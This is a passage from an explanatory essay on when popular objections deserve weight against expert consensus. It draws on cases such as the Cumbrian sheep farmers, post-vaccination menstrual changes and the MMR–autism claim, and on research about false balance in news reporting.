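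Later work has qualified the finding about consensus. Connor Desai, Xie and Hayes (2022), in *Getting to the Source of the Illusion of Consensus*, argued that participants may have been unsure whether the different primary sources were independent. Two economists may use the same government statistics, for example, in which case their agreement deserves less extra confidence than it seems to. The researchers found the illusion again when they left the sources' independence unclear, but participants were more persuaded by the true consensus when that independence was made obvious.

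*Utilizing Simple Cues to Informational Dependency* (Mercier and Miton, 2019) found that people account for dependence if the cues are simple enough, such as being told that several people got their information from one person. People have more trouble when the dependence is abstract or statistical.

Readers seem able to tell repetition from corroboration when someone shows them clearly where each report came from. News stories and social media posts seldom include that information, and a poll figure never does. A reader who learns that 57% of adults call a food unsafe can't tell whether those adults had separate reasons or had all seen the same documentary.

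### A petition with 31,000 signatures

An organised campaign can gather many supporters, few of whom reached the objection independently. In 1998 the Oregon Institute of Science and Medicine, a small private organisation, began collecting signatures from American scientists for what became the Global Warming Petition Project. About 31,000 people have signed its statement that there is no convincing evidence that human greenhouse gas emissions are causing, or will cause, catastrophic heating of the atmosphere. Opponents of the climate consensus often cite that total.

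Anyone with a bachelor's degree or higher in a scientific field, which the organisers took to include engineering and medicine, could sign. American universities awarded roughly ten million such degrees between the early 1970s and the late 2000s, so the 31,000 signatories are about 0.3% of those eligible. Ten million is a rough estimate of the number eligible, because some people hold several degrees and some graduates have died, but halving it would raise the share only to 0.6%.

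Most of the 99.7% who did not sign the petition probably never saw it, and some who agreed with it will not have bothered to reply, so a missing signature does not mean that someone rejects it. The petition therefore cannot show how common the signatories' view is among scientists, which would take a survey of a random sample. It does disprove the claim that no science graduate doubts the consensus.

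The signatories also shared a source. The organisers sent out the petition with a covering letter from Frederick Seitz, a former president of the National Academy of Sciences, and an article arguing that carbon dioxide was harmless or beneficial. The article's layout resembled that of the Academy's own journal, and the Academy publicly distanced itself from the petition. Some signatories may have studied the climate closely before they signed. But if the correlation between their errors were only 0.01, all 31,000 would still be equivalent, by the formula, to about 100 independent people, and most of those would be judging a subject outside their own field.

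The number of signatures is evidence against the consensus only if the campaign would have struggled to collect that many if the consensus were right. The campaign needed to persuade about one eligible graduate in 320. In Pew's 2014 survey, about one AAAS scientist in eight did not call GM food safe. A campaign that wrote to enough graduates could probably fill a similar petition against GM food, whether or not the food was dangerous.

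## Whether the public knows something specialists have missed

A few people who have seen something that specialists have not can add far more evidence than a crowd of any size that got its objection from a single leaflet. Some objections are also about what people are willing to accept. Laypeople may have standing on these that specialists lack, because they are the ones who will take a medicine or live beside an industrial plant.

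### Cumbrian sheep farmers after Chernobyl

In early May 1986, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto Britain's hills. Officials said there was no risk to health. On 20 June the Ministry of Agriculture banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in parts of Cumbria, in north-west England, and North Wales. It said the ban would last three weeks, but on 24 July extended it indefinitely. Nisbet (2026) reports in *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK* that the restrictions affected about 9,000 farms and more than four million sheep, and that the last of them ended in June 2012.

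The three-week forecast was reasonable given the scientists' assumption that the soil would trap the caesium, as lowland clay does. The ministry had found 1,500 becquerels per kilogram in Cumbrian lamb (a becquerel is one radioactive decay per second), and the limit was 1,000. A lamb excretes about half of its caesium every 12 days, so one eating clean grass would have dropped below the limit in about a week and reached roughly 450 after three weeks. But caesium stays mobile in acid, peaty hill soil and plants take it up again, so the lambs kept eating contaminated grass.

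Although the farmers didn't know this chemistry, they understood sheep. The sociologist Brian Wynne drew on long interviews with them in *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992). He describes an experiment in which scientists spread bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium, on hillside plots and fenced sheep in to graze there. The farmers warned that sheep used to roaming the open fells would lose condition behind a fence, which would ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored them, and later abandoned the work for the reasons the farmers had given. Officials also told farmers to keep lambs longer on the cleaner valley pasture, but there was so little of it that one farmer said it would "be reduced to a desert in days".

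Many farmers also doubted that the caesium came from Chernobyl. The worst-affected area lay close to the Sellafield nuclear complex, where a reactor had caught fire in 1957, when the site was called Windscale. Government scientists answered that the ratio between two forms of caesium is about two to one in Chernobyl fallout and ten to one in Sellafield's, and that the hill samples matched Chernobyl. They later admitted that only about half of the caesium came from Chernobyl. The rest came from sources including weapons tests and the Windscale fire.

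So the farmers were partly right about the source, and they had at least one good reason for their view. When they asked the ministry for fell-top measurements from before 1986, it produced none.

An opinion poll could easily have missed all this. The farmers had relatives and neighbours who worked at Sellafield, and they kept their suspicions out of media interviews. Wynne thinks an attitude survey might have recorded them as "don't knows". The number of farmers mattered little, because one experienced shepherd could have warned the scientists about the fences.

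Wynne's larger claim is that the farmers and the scientists were each defending a social identity. *Woolly thinking in the field*, a review in Times Higher Education, questions that reading. The warning about fenced sheep was correct either way. The case shows that local objectors can know things specialists don't, but we can't infer from one well-chosen example how often they do.

### Menstrual changes after COVID-19 vaccination

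In 2021 many women reported late, heavy or unexpected periods after a COVID-19 vaccination. The immunologist Victoria Male noted in the *BMJ* that the British medicines regulator had received more than 30,000 such reports by early September. The regulator said the reports did not support a link, because they were few compared with the number of people vaccinated and with how common menstrual problems are generally.

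The regulator had a point, since periods vary and some of those millions of women would have had an unusual one by coincidence. But it had little other evidence to rely on. *Associations Among Menstrual Cycle Length, Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19), and Vaccination* (Alvergne, Boniface and colleagues, 2023) lists the effects of vaccines and infection on the menstrual cycle among the gaps in knowledge that the pandemic exposed.

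Alison Edelman, an obstetrics researcher in Oregon, and her colleagues filled part of the gap with records from cycle-tracking apps. The records let them compare each woman's cycles before and after vaccination, and vaccinated women with unvaccinated ones. *Menstrual disturbance associated with COVID-19 vaccines*, a review, summarises their two 2022 studies. Among 3,959 American users, cycle length differed by less than a day between vaccinated and unvaccinated women. Among 19,622 users worldwide, cycles lengthened by 0.71 days with the first dose and 0.56 days with the second, then returned to normal in the next cycle. Another review, *Menstrual disorders following COVID-19 vaccination*, gives a margin of error for the first-dose figure that runs from about half a day to a day.

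*Covid-19 vaccination and menstrual cycle length in the Apple Women's Health Study* found much the same in a separate group of 9,652 people, with cycles longer by 0.50 days after the first dose of an mRNA vaccine and 0.39 days after the second. When the first dose fell before ovulation, the increase was nearly a day. Boniface, Darney and colleagues (2025), in *Menstrual Cycle Length Changes Following Vaccination Against Influenza Alone or With COVID-19*, also found a similar delay after flu vaccination, and Alvergne and colleagues found one after COVID-19 itself.

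The average delay can be small even if some women had long delays. If 93 women in 100 had no change and the other 7 had their periods ten days late, the average delay would be 0.7 days. Payne, Edelman and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Older adolescents and young adults may be at higher risk* that the change may be larger in younger women. Cycle length also does not measure heavier bleeding, which in October 2022 the European Medicines Agency's safety committee recommended listing as a side effect of the mRNA vaccines.

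The women had noticed something real that specialists had not measured. Their reports did not support the rumour then spreading that the vaccines caused infertility. A delay that disappears in the next cycle is much less serious than infertility, and a Boston University study of couples trying to conceive found no drop in fertility after women were vaccinated.

### Vaccines and autism

Parents who blamed a vaccine for their child's autism were also drawing on what they had observed. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield and colleagues described 12 children in *The Lancet*. In eight cases, the parents or a doctor linked the onset of behavioural symptoms to the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. The journal retracted the paper in 2010, after a British medical tribunal found that Wakefield had acted dishonestly.

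Many parents with no connection to Wakefield had really seen the same sequence of events. Children usually get their first MMR dose soon after their first birthday, and parents often notice signs of autism in the following year. Suppose that 600,000 children are vaccinated each year, that 1% of them are autistic, and that half of those children's parents first notice signs within twelve months of the injection. That makes 3,000 families, and if the timing is spread evenly, about 250 of them will notice the signs in the first month, even if the vaccine has no effect.

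No family can tell from its own experience whether it is one of those 250, but researchers can test whether autism is more common among vaccinated children by comparing them with unvaccinated ones. A Danish study published in 2019 followed 657,461 children and found that the vaccinated ones were diagnosed with autism at 0.93 times the rate of the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Other large studies have also found no increase.

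The belief has nevertheless spread. In Gallup polls, the share of Americans who said vaccines cause autism rose from 6% in 2015 to 13% in 2024, when another 51% were unsure. In November 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention changed its website to say that studies had not ruled out a link. The Danish results have not changed, and American medical societies objected to the new wording.

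The reports about periods and about autism both began with people noticing a change after an injection. Researchers could tell the two apart only by making a comparison that no individual could make. A large number of first-hand reports is a good reason to make that comparison, but it does not predict the result.

### Errors that whole populations share

Reno, Nevada, is about 86 miles further west than Los Angeles, but people often say it is east, because most of Nevada is east of most of California. This example, including the distance, comes from Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* People who get it wrong need not have copied anybody, because they are all reasoning from the same rough idea of where the two states are.

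Intuitions about the economy can work this way. *Economic Experts versus Average Americans* (Sapienza and Zingales, 2013) compared the answers of about 1,000 American households with those of a panel of 41 leading economists. One statement was that "Buy American" rules, which require the government to favour domestic suppliers, have a positive effect on manufacturing employment. Seventy-six per cent of the public agreed, compared with 11% of the economists. Another 31% of the economists were uncertain or had no opinion, and 57% disagreed.

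When a factory wins a government contract, the whole town can see the people it hires. The jobs lost elsewhere, for example because other manufacturers have to pay more for steel, are scattered, and nobody can identify who would have held them. The town would see a benefit whether the rules added or destroyed jobs overall, so public support is very weak evidence about the total. The public may still be right. Matilde Bombardini and colleagues estimated in a 2024 working paper that the rules had created up to 100,000 jobs, at a cost of more than $110,000 each, but they needed procurement records and a model of trade to make that estimate.

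The economist Bryan Caplan found that the public's differences with economists mostly lean the same way, so polling more people would not cancel them out. Offsetting Behaviour's *Why we cannot have nice things* (2013) summarises his work as showing that the public is more pessimistic than economists, more hostile to foreigners and business, and more supportive of policies that create work for its own sake. These differences remained after Caplan adjusted for income, education and ideology.

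A newer comparison, Economics Observatory's *How do the views of experts and the public differ*, found a similar gap, but its sample is tiny. Among those who gave an opinion, 80% of the public and 7% of economists thought that banning large companies from charging excessive prices during a market shock would serve the US economy well. Only about 40 of the 100 members of the public gave an opinion. Some of them may also have meant that such prices are unfair, which an economist's forecast of shortages would not refute.

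### Objections about values and acceptable risk

In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic reported that members of the League of Women Voters and college students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it 20th. The experts' rankings closely followed estimates of annual deaths. Laypeople's estimates of annual deaths were fairly close to the experts' figures, but their judgements of risk also reflected other factors, such as whether a hazard could kill many people at once or threaten future generations, and whether people could control their exposure.

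One technology might kill 100 people every year, and another might kill nobody for 99 years and then 10,000 in a day. The average is the same, but a town might reasonably accept the first and refuse the second without making a factual mistake. To know whether a risk is acceptable to the people who would bear it, officials have to ask them, so a poll of those people is direct evidence.

Wynne (2008), replying to his critics, asks whether public dissent is about knowledge or about "concerns and meanings". Often it is about both. One way to separate them is to ask whether someone would drop the objection if the disputed fact turned out differently. A parent who opposes compulsory vaccination only because she thinks the vaccine causes autism ought to change her mind if she accepts the Danish study, but one who thinks the state should never compel a medical treatment can accept the study and still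 object.

Apparent errors of fact can also be disagreements about what to assume. Sapienza and Zingales found that 93% of the economists they surveyed agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy standards for cars, compared with 23% of the public. Telling people that nearly all economists agreed raised public agreement only to 26%. Among those who preferred the standards, only 17% said they would switch if the government promised to offset the tax by cutting their other taxes. Of those who would not, 51% said they did not trust the government to return the money. Whether governments keep such promises is a factual question that the economists' answer did not address.

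Some disputes over the Cumbrian sheep were also about values. In 1997 independent scientists asked farmers and others about alternatives to the restrictions, such as dosing sheep with a compound that reduces the caesium they absorb. Nisbet reports that the farmers or other groups rejected many of the proposals, some because they would harm the lamb's image as an organic product. A later assessment found that without restrictions even the most exposed consumers would receive at most 0.21 millisieverts of radiation a year, well under the usual limit of 1. Specialists could calculate that dose, but people who ate or sold the lamb were entitled to a say in whether it was low enough. The government consulted the public before it lifted the restrictions.

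### The "surprisingly popular" answer

If a few people know something that most do not, their answer will usually lose in a poll. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, propose a way to recover it. They ask people for their own answer and a prediction of how others will answer, then choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

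Their example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but most people say yes because Philadelphia is a large, historic city in the state. Those who say yes expect almost everyone to agree. Those who say no tend to know that the capital is Harrisburg and that most people don't know this, so they expect to be outnumbered. The average prediction for "yes" is therefore very high, and the actual vote falls short of it, which makes "no" the surprisingly popular answer.

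Asking people how confident they are would not be enough. Prelec and colleagues prove this with two idealised questions, one about Philadelphia and one about Columbia, which really is the capital of South Carolina:

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say no | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the share who will say yes | 81% | 42% |
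| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

The votes and the confidence are identical in the two models, but the correct answers differ. In the Philadelphia model, 67% of people say yes if the city is not the capital, and 95% would say yes if it were. People know these two figures but not which case they are in, so they predict a yes vote between the two. The actual vote of 67% is therefore below their predictions. In the Columbia model, 17% say yes if the city is not the capital and 67% if it is, so the actual vote of 67% is above the predictions.

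In tests on 490 questions, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was largest for state capitals, at 48%, and only 14% for general knowledge. The method also helped with pricing artworks. People know that expensive works are rare, and when each voter allows for this, the vote counts the same knowledge many times. The average art professional had a 30% chance of placing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but a majority of the professionals did so only 10% of the time. The method in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high valuation from 50% to about 25%.

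Later tests on forecasts were less impressive. Rutchick and colleagues compared the method with majority vote on sports and elections:

| Forecast | Who made it | Majority vote correct | Surprisingly popular answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 216 football games | All the students | 53.9% | 51.4% |
| 216 football games | Top scorers on a football quiz | 59.0% | 60.2% |
| 110 US elections | All participants | 79.1% | 80.0% |
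| 110 US elections | Top scorers on a politics quiz | 79.6% | 82.7% |
| 110 US elections | People who called themselves experts | 77.3% | 71.8% |
| 465 basketball games | Mostly knowledgeable fans | 65.9% | 67.3% |

The method did slightly better when participants had shown their knowledge on a quiz, but some of these gains amount to two or three games. Statistical forecasts from the website FiveThirtyEight beat it in all three studies. An earlier exploratory study, *Testing the ability of the surprisingly popular method to predict NFL games*, reported that the method outperformed every alternative, although Rutchick and colleagues read the study's results as showing that it did worse than a simple majority. *Hidden Experts in the Crowd* describes a newer version that also uses people's confidence.

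The method also helps less when a crowd has no strong shared bias to correct. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, studied ways to combine answers from several AI language models and proved that, under their assumptions, majority vote does at least as well as this method on average. They think this is because these models have much weaker systematic biases than human crowds.

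Prelec told Scientific American's *Hive Mind* that people with more knowledge often know that others lack it, but that minorities can also be "wildly off-bat". This is a serious problem for popular objections. Suppose 13% of poll respondents think vaccines cause autism, but respondents predicted on average that only 8% would. The belief would be surprisingly popular, so the method would select it as correct. People who are wrong can be just as sure as the Cumbrian farmers were that they know something others have missed. Prelec and colleagues say that the method can only find the answer that best fits the evidence people have.

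### Questions that sort the cases

To judge whether the people raising an objection may know something specialists have missed, it helps to ask whether they observed anything themselves, whether specialists had already looked for it, and whether anyone has tested the objection since.

| Objection | Did the objectors observe something themselves? | Had specialists looked for it? | What did later tests find? |
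|---|---|---|---|
| Fenced fell sheep will lose condition | Yes, through years of work with sheep | No | The farmers were right |
| Sellafield contaminated the fells | They saw that the worst area was near the plant | They had no fell-top data from before 1986 to show | About half of the caesium was not from Chernobyl |
| COVID-19 vaccines change periods | Yes | Hardly at all | A delay averaging under a day, gone by the next cycle |
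| Vaccines cause autism | They saw the timing, but could not see the cause | Not in large studies at first | No increase in autism |
| "Buy American" rules help manufacturing jobs | They saw jobs gained, but not jobs lost | Yes | Some jobs gained, at a high cost |

An objection most deserves a study when people have noticed something and nobody has looked for it. This was true of reports of changes to periods after COVID vaccination in early 2021, and of reports of autism after MMR vaccination in 1998, before the large studies. The case for a new study is much weaker for GM food, because few objectors say it has harmed them and specialists have already looked for harm.

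The test also has to match the objection. The app studies measured cycle length, so they could neither confirm nor refute reports of heavier bleeding. The Danish study was about MMR, so it does not resolve a parent's worry about an ingredient in a different vaccine, although other studies may. An objection based on values needs no laboratory test, but officials can find out how many people share it and whether they would still hold it once they knew the facts.

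## What readers take from "critics say" and "many people worry"

News stories often introduce a popular objection with "critics say" or "many people worry". These vague attributions attribute a view to people without specifying who they are or how many hold it. Such statements are nearly always true, but readers may draw false conclusions from them.

### What the phrases state and what they suggest

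"Critics say GM maize damages the liver" is true if two people have said so, even if neither knows anything about livers or maize. Most readers will imagine a larger group who know something about the subject and whose complaint nobody has answered.

A sentence can convey more than it states. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice argued that listeners assume speakers are trying to be helpful, and in particular that what they say is relevant. If a driver says he is out of petrol and a passer-by tells him there is a garage round the corner, he will assume she thinks it is open, because her remark would otherwise be pointless. Grice called this kind of unstated suggestion an implicature.

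A newspaper article has room for only a few of the things people have said about GM maize. The opinions of two uninformed people would be irrelevant to whether it is safe, so a reader who trusts the reporter will suppose that the critics are competent and fairly numerous. The impression that nobody has answered them comes from another of Grice's maxims, to give as much information as the listener needs. Readers would want to know about a good answer, so if the article doesn't give one, they may conclude that there isn't one.

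A writer can cancel an implicature without contradiction. "Critics say GM maize damages the liver, but there are only two of them and toxicologists have answered both" is odd but consistent. A writer who doesn't cancel the implicature shares the blame if readers are misled. *The epistemic dangers of journalistic balance* argues that readers of falsely balanced reports are often reasoning sensibly from the little evidence they have, and that news organisations can foresee their conclusions.

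Other stock phrases work in the same way:

| Phrase | Enough to make it true | What a reader may suppose |
|---|---|---|
| "Critics say" | Two critics said it | The critics know the subject and nobody has answered them |
| "Many people worry" | A large number of people, even if they are a small share | Most people worry, and with good reason |
| "Some experts question" | Two experts in any field | Specialists in this field disagree |
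| "The debate continues" | Somebody is still arguing | The evidence is inconclusive |

"Many" is especially vague because it can describe a large number of people who are a small share of the population. In the European Food Safety Authority's 2025 survey, 9% of respondents chose new biotechnology as a food topic that most concerned them. That share of the European Union's adults is more than 30 million people, so "many people worry about genome-edited food" would be true even though about nine in ten respondents did not choose it.

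"Worry" is ambiguous too. Someone can worry about a food while thinking it is probably safe, and someone else can be sure it is harmful and avoid it without worrying. Pew's 2014 poll asked whether GM food was safe or unsafe to eat, so it did not measure how many people worry. Describing the claim that a food is unsafe as a worry also makes it harder to answer with evidence, because the reply can sound like a complaint about someone's feelings.

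Journalists sometimes quote a claim to tell readers about the speaker. According to *The epistemic dangers of journalistic balance*, Simion (2016) takes this possibility into account in *Epistemic norms and 'he said/she said' reporting*. If a health minister says that vaccines cause autism, that is news even though the claim is false, because voters learn something about the minister. Quoting unnamed critics cannot serve this purpose because readers don't know who the critics are.

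### Giving an objection a platform

Levy (2019) argues in *Why No-Platforming is Sometimes a Justifiable Position* that printing an objection can also be evidence for it. He discusses whether universities and other institutions should refuse to host certain speakers. An invitation from a respected institution is higher-order evidence that the speaker is competent and sincere, because the institution chose her over many others. Someone who speaks from a soapbox in Hyde Park gains no credibility from it, because he chose himself.

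Levy's example is *Root Cause*, a 2019 documentary that claimed root-canal treatment causes cancer. He thinks being offered on Netflix and Amazon gave the film a little credibility that it would not have had on YouTube, where anyone can post.

He argues that a rebuttal doesn't remove this kind of evidence. If a university invites someone who denies climate change, a second speaker can refute everything she says about the climate, but the university will still have judged her worth hearing. That evidence weakens only if the audience learns something about how she was chosen, such as that she gave the university a large donation or is the dean's cousin.

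Vague attribution is worse than quoting a named critic. A newspaper that writes "critics say" has chosen the critics' view from among many, which lends it some of the newspaper's credibility. But without a name, readers cannot find out whether the critic sells a rival product or has no training in the subject, so they cannot discount the view accordingly.

Levy concludes that institutions are sometimes justified in refusing a platform to someone whose view they know to be false. His later paper, *No-Platforming and Higher-Order Evidence, or Anti-Anti-No-Platforming*, defends a position that *Weighing the costs* describes as more modest. In reply to a reader, Levy acknowledged the risk that a rejected speaker can present the refusal as a sign that she is telling an unwelcome truth. *Not up for debate*, an article from April 2026, offers further reasons against exclusion, even on settled questions.

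Reporters, unlike debate hosts, can describe an objection themselves and explain why they are including it. A newspaper might write, "We mention this claim because most adults believe it," which gives readers a reason for the choice other than the claim's merit. Readers who accept that explanation should no longer treat the claim's appearance in the newspaper as evidence for it. It is less certain that they do, as an experiment described below suggests.

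### When a weak argument counts against its own side

An objection may also lose support because a report makes it look weak. *A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2022) studies how this happens with a game about five hidden sticks, each between one and nine inches long. A judge must decide whether the sticks average more than five inches. One contestant wins if the judge says yes, and the other wins if the judge says no. Both contestants can see all the sticks, but each may show the judge only one.

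Suppose the contestant who wants a "longer" verdict shows a six-inch stick, and the lengths are spread evenly between one and nine inches. If she picked the stick at random, it slightly favours her, because the other four should average five inches and all five should average 5.2. But if she showed the longest stick she had, the other four are all shorter than six inches and should average 3.5. The expected average of all five is then only four inches, which counts against her. Her longest stick would have to be longer than about 7.7 inches to help her case.

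The researchers analysed answers from 723 people, who first said which stick they expected a contestant to show from an example set and then acted as judges. About two-thirds (485 people) expected the contestant to show the strongest stick. When these people saw a weak stick, their average rating was 34.7 on a scale where 50 was neutral, so the evidence backfired. The other 238 expected a weaker stick than the strongest, and their average rating after weak evidence was 50.1. The researchers did not assign these expectations at random, so some other difference between the groups may have contributed to the result.

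A campaigner's weak argument for a popular objection could backfire in the same way. Suppose a leaflet against GM food says only that most people think it is unsafe. A reader who already knew the poll figure gives the objection a 20% chance of being sound, or odds of 1 to 4. If the objection were sound, the campaign would probably have a study of harm to cite, so the reader thinks it would rely on the poll alone with probability 0.3. If the objection were unsound, the reader puts that probability at 0.9. The likelihood ratio is 1/3, which lowers the odds that the objection is sound to 1 to 12, or a chance of about 8%.

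News reports are different because reporters are not supposed to be arguing for the objection. A reader who thinks the reporter is neutral has no reason to expect the best argument available, and so should learn little from a weak one. If the reader suspects that the reporter sides with the specialists, a weak objection may only suggest that the reporter chose it over better ones. A writer therefore cannot count on readers to discount a weak objection.

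### An experiment with exact figures

Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether opposing comments mislead people who also know exactly how many experts are on each side. All participants saw the full count. Some also saw two opposing comments and were told that one came from each side.

His first three experiments used reviews of ten unnamed films. Critics had largely agreed that five were good, and had given the other five mixed reviews. Participants saw how many reviews of each film were positive, mixed or negative, and estimated its overall score out of 100. One group also read two excerpts, one from the most positive review and one from the most negative.

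People who read the excerpts distinguished less sharply between the good films and the mediocre ones. The effect was fairly small in the first two experiments, at 0.29 and 0.35 standard deviations. It was 0.59 in the third, where participants had to rate each excerpt before they estimated the film's score. Even then, the average estimate for the good films fell only from 88.9 to 84.0. Koehler also compared the estimates with the films' true scores and found that the excerpts made people significantly less accurate only in the first experiment.

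In the third experiment, participants who read the excerpts also reported about 1.1 standard deviations less agreement among the reviewers. But they had just read two conflicting reviews of every film, and one of the statements they rated was that the reviews often disagreed. Some of them may have been accurately describing the excerpts rather than misjudging the reviewers as a whole.

The second study, which used economics, is closer to a typical news story. Koehler took four statements from a real panel of economists at leading American universities:

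| Statement | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars | 93% | 5% | 2% |
| Letting taxis charge more when demand is high benefits consumers | 86% | 10% | 4% |
| Automation is a central reason why typical US wages have stagnated | 40% | 35% | 24% |
| A higher federal minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs | 38% | 27% | 36% |

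Each participant saw one statement and its percentages. Some also saw two real comments, one from an economist who agreed and one from an economist who disagreed. The dissenter on the carbon tax thought a large enough tax wasn't feasible worldwide. The dissenter on taxi fares conceded that higher prices were probably a good policy but said some people would lose.

Participants then rated how much the panel agreed, estimated the probability that two economists chosen at random would share an opinion, and predicted how many of 20 further economists would agree with the statement. The percentages are enough to calculate the probability for two economists, and the comments don't change it. The chance that both agree, both are uncertain or both disagree is about 0.93² + 0.05² + 0.02², or 87%, on the carbon tax and about 35% on the minimum wage.

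Koehler analysed answers from 393 people. On the three measures combined, the comments reduced the perceived difference between the high-consensus and low-consensus issues, mainly by making people see less agreement on the carbon tax and taxi fares. Perceptions of the other two issues changed little. The reduction was modest, accounting for about 3% of the variation in answers that the other factors in the analysis had not explained (partial eta squared = 0.028).

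The effect was also statistically significant for the agreement rating and for the question about two economists (p = .033), but not for the prediction about 20 more economists (p = .107). That last question comes closest to asking people to copy a figure from the table, since 93% of 20 is about 19. The comments may have had less influence on answers that people could take almost directly from the figures, but one non-significant result is weak evidence for this.

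Participants also said whether the economists agreed enough to guide government policy. Those who saw the comments again distinguished less between the high-consensus and low-consensus issues (p = .006, partial η² = 0.019). A reader could remember that 93% of economists favoured a carbon tax and still think the government should wait.

Koehler found no detectable difference in perceived agreement between putting the table before the comments and putting it after them. Telling people how he had selected the comments was not enough to correct their impression either. He suggests several explanations. People may make too little allowance for how someone chose an example, as in an older experiment where participants generalised from one cruel prison guard even though they knew he was unusual. They may also divide opinion into two camps and shift their estimates towards an even split, or feel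 less certain whenever they see a conflict.

He thinks it less likely that the comments simply distracted people from the figures, because two typical film reviews did not have the same effect as two extreme ones. That argument is not very strong, because in the experiment he cites, the results for typical reviews lay between those of the other two groups and did not differ significantly from either.

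### False balance about vaccines and the climate

Koehler chose subjects on which few participants would have firm opinions, but other researchers have used news articles on more familiar disputes. He reports that Graham Dixon, Christopher Clarke and colleagues gave people newspaper articles about vaccines and autism. Some presented only the dominant expert view that there is no link, while others balanced it with claims that there is one. Readers of the balanced articles thought experts disagreed more and were less certain.

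Two other studies he describes had mixed results. In one, adding a disagreeing expert's comments to an article did not reliably change how certain the science seemed to readers, but mentioning other studies with opposite results did. In the other, a pair of conflicting articles made readers see more uncertainty on one issue and less on another.

In *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker (2017) tested a mock news article about global warming. It first presented scientists whose research showed that people are causing the warming, then contrarian scientists who rejected this and offered other explanations. A control group that did not see the article estimated, on average, that 68.9% of climate scientists agreed that humans are causing global warming. Among people who read only the article, the average estimate was 63.5%.

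That drop of 5.4 percentage points is about a quarter of a standard deviation and was only just significant (p = .046). The article had no significant effect on the researchers' other measures, including trust in scientists and support for climate policy. Readers' acceptance that humans are warming the planet was 0.15 points lower on a five-point scale. With about 140 people in each group, the margin of error runs from a fall of about 0.36 points to a rise of 0.06, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the article changed people's beliefs about the climate.

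Imundo and Rapp (2021) ran three further experiments on climate change. Contrarian views lowered participants' estimates of expert agreement, even when they appeared beside the consensus view and whether or not the contrarian was an expert. A non-expert's disagreement with climate scientists is not evidence that the scientists disagree among themselves, but participants apparently treated it as if it were. The finding matters for popular objections because most people who hold them are not experts either.

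### Stating where the evidence lies

The usual remedy for false balance is a weight-of-evidence statement, which tells the reader where most evidence or expert opinion lies. Cook and colleagues gave some participants a text about the 97% agreement among climate scientists before they read the balanced article. These participants estimated the agreement at 86.1% on average, compared with 63.5% for those who read the article alone. Some of this difference may be due to participants repeating a number they had just read.

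The researchers also tested a warning, which they called an inoculation. It described how the tobacco industry had staged a false debate to confuse the public about scientists' views. People who read the warning before the article gave an average estimate of 70.0%, close to the control group's. The warning offset the article's effect, but it left out how many climate scientists agree, so readers couldn't learn the true figure from it. Adding the warning to the 97% text worked no better than the text alone.

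In Imundo's experiments, the statement about the evidence came after the contrarian view. Northwestern University's *False balance in news coverage of climate change* reports that stressing the experts' consensus led people to give less weight to those who deny climate change. It quotes Rapp saying that people use the consensus view when reminded of it.

Cook and colleagues' result is compatible with Koehler's because the experiments made different comparisons. Cook and colleagues compared a balanced article with the same article plus a statement of the consensus, and found that the statement helped a great deal. Koehler gave all participants the figures and found that opposing comments still misled them somewhat. A writer who has decided to quote both sides should therefore also state the weight of evidence, but the quotes may still make the experts look more divided than they are.

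The wording of the statement may matter too. Koehler cites earlier research in which a phrase such as "one of the few who disagrees" did not entirely undo the effect of false balance. He also describes a study by Dixon, Clarke and colleagues in which figures better protected readers' own beliefs about vaccines when shown beside a photograph of one or more scientists who held the majority view. Koehler presented his own figures in a bare table but gave the dissenting economist a comment and a silhouette, so a more vivid presentation of the majority might have reduced the effect.

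### Whether beliefs follow

A reader can learn that nearly all experts agree and still not believe them. Researchers who call perceived consensus a "gateway belief" think that correcting people's estimates of expert agreement leads them to change other beliefs, and eventually their views on policy. The legal scholar Dan Kahan challenged this in *The "Gateway Belief" Illusion* (2017), which reanalysed an experiment in which Sander van der Linden and colleagues told Americans about the 97% consensus on climate change. The message raised people's estimates of scientific agreement, but Kahan found that their beliefs about climate change and their support for action did not differ significantly from those of a control group.

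Kahan has also argued that people's values influence whom they count as an expert. Someone who dislikes regulation may hear that 97% of climate scientists agree and decide that those scientists aren't real experts. Someone who already distrusts the scientists who assess GM food could dismiss their agreement in the same way.

Cook and colleagues' results partly support Kahan. Among people who read the balanced article, those who had first seen the consensus text estimated expert agreement 22.6 points higher on average, but their acceptance of human-caused warming was only 0.27 points higher on the five-point scale. In the full analysis, the text's effect on acceptance fell just short of significance (p = .066).

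These figures also show why such effects are hard to detect. If acceptance changes in proportion to perceived agreement, the 5.4-point drop caused by false balance would lower acceptance by only about 0.06 points. An experiment would need roughly 3,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting it. A 2024 study of more than 10,000 people in 27 countries found that messages about the climate consensus raised estimates of scientific agreement. The messages also slightly increased belief in climate change and worry about it, but did not directly increase support for public action.

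The evidence on political polarisation is mixed. In the experiment with the balanced article, the consensus text narrowed the gap in perceived agreement between supporters and opponents of free markets. An earlier study found that American supporters of free markets became less accepting of climate science after a similar message.

Kahan's criticism matters to campaigners who want to change people's minds, but it is less of a problem for reporters. A reader who thinks GM food is dangerous but knows the reviewers disagree with her has been accurately informed about the reviewers. She can look at their reasons or explain why she distrusts them, which she wouldn't know to do if she thought the reviewers were evenly divided.

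### Answering the objection

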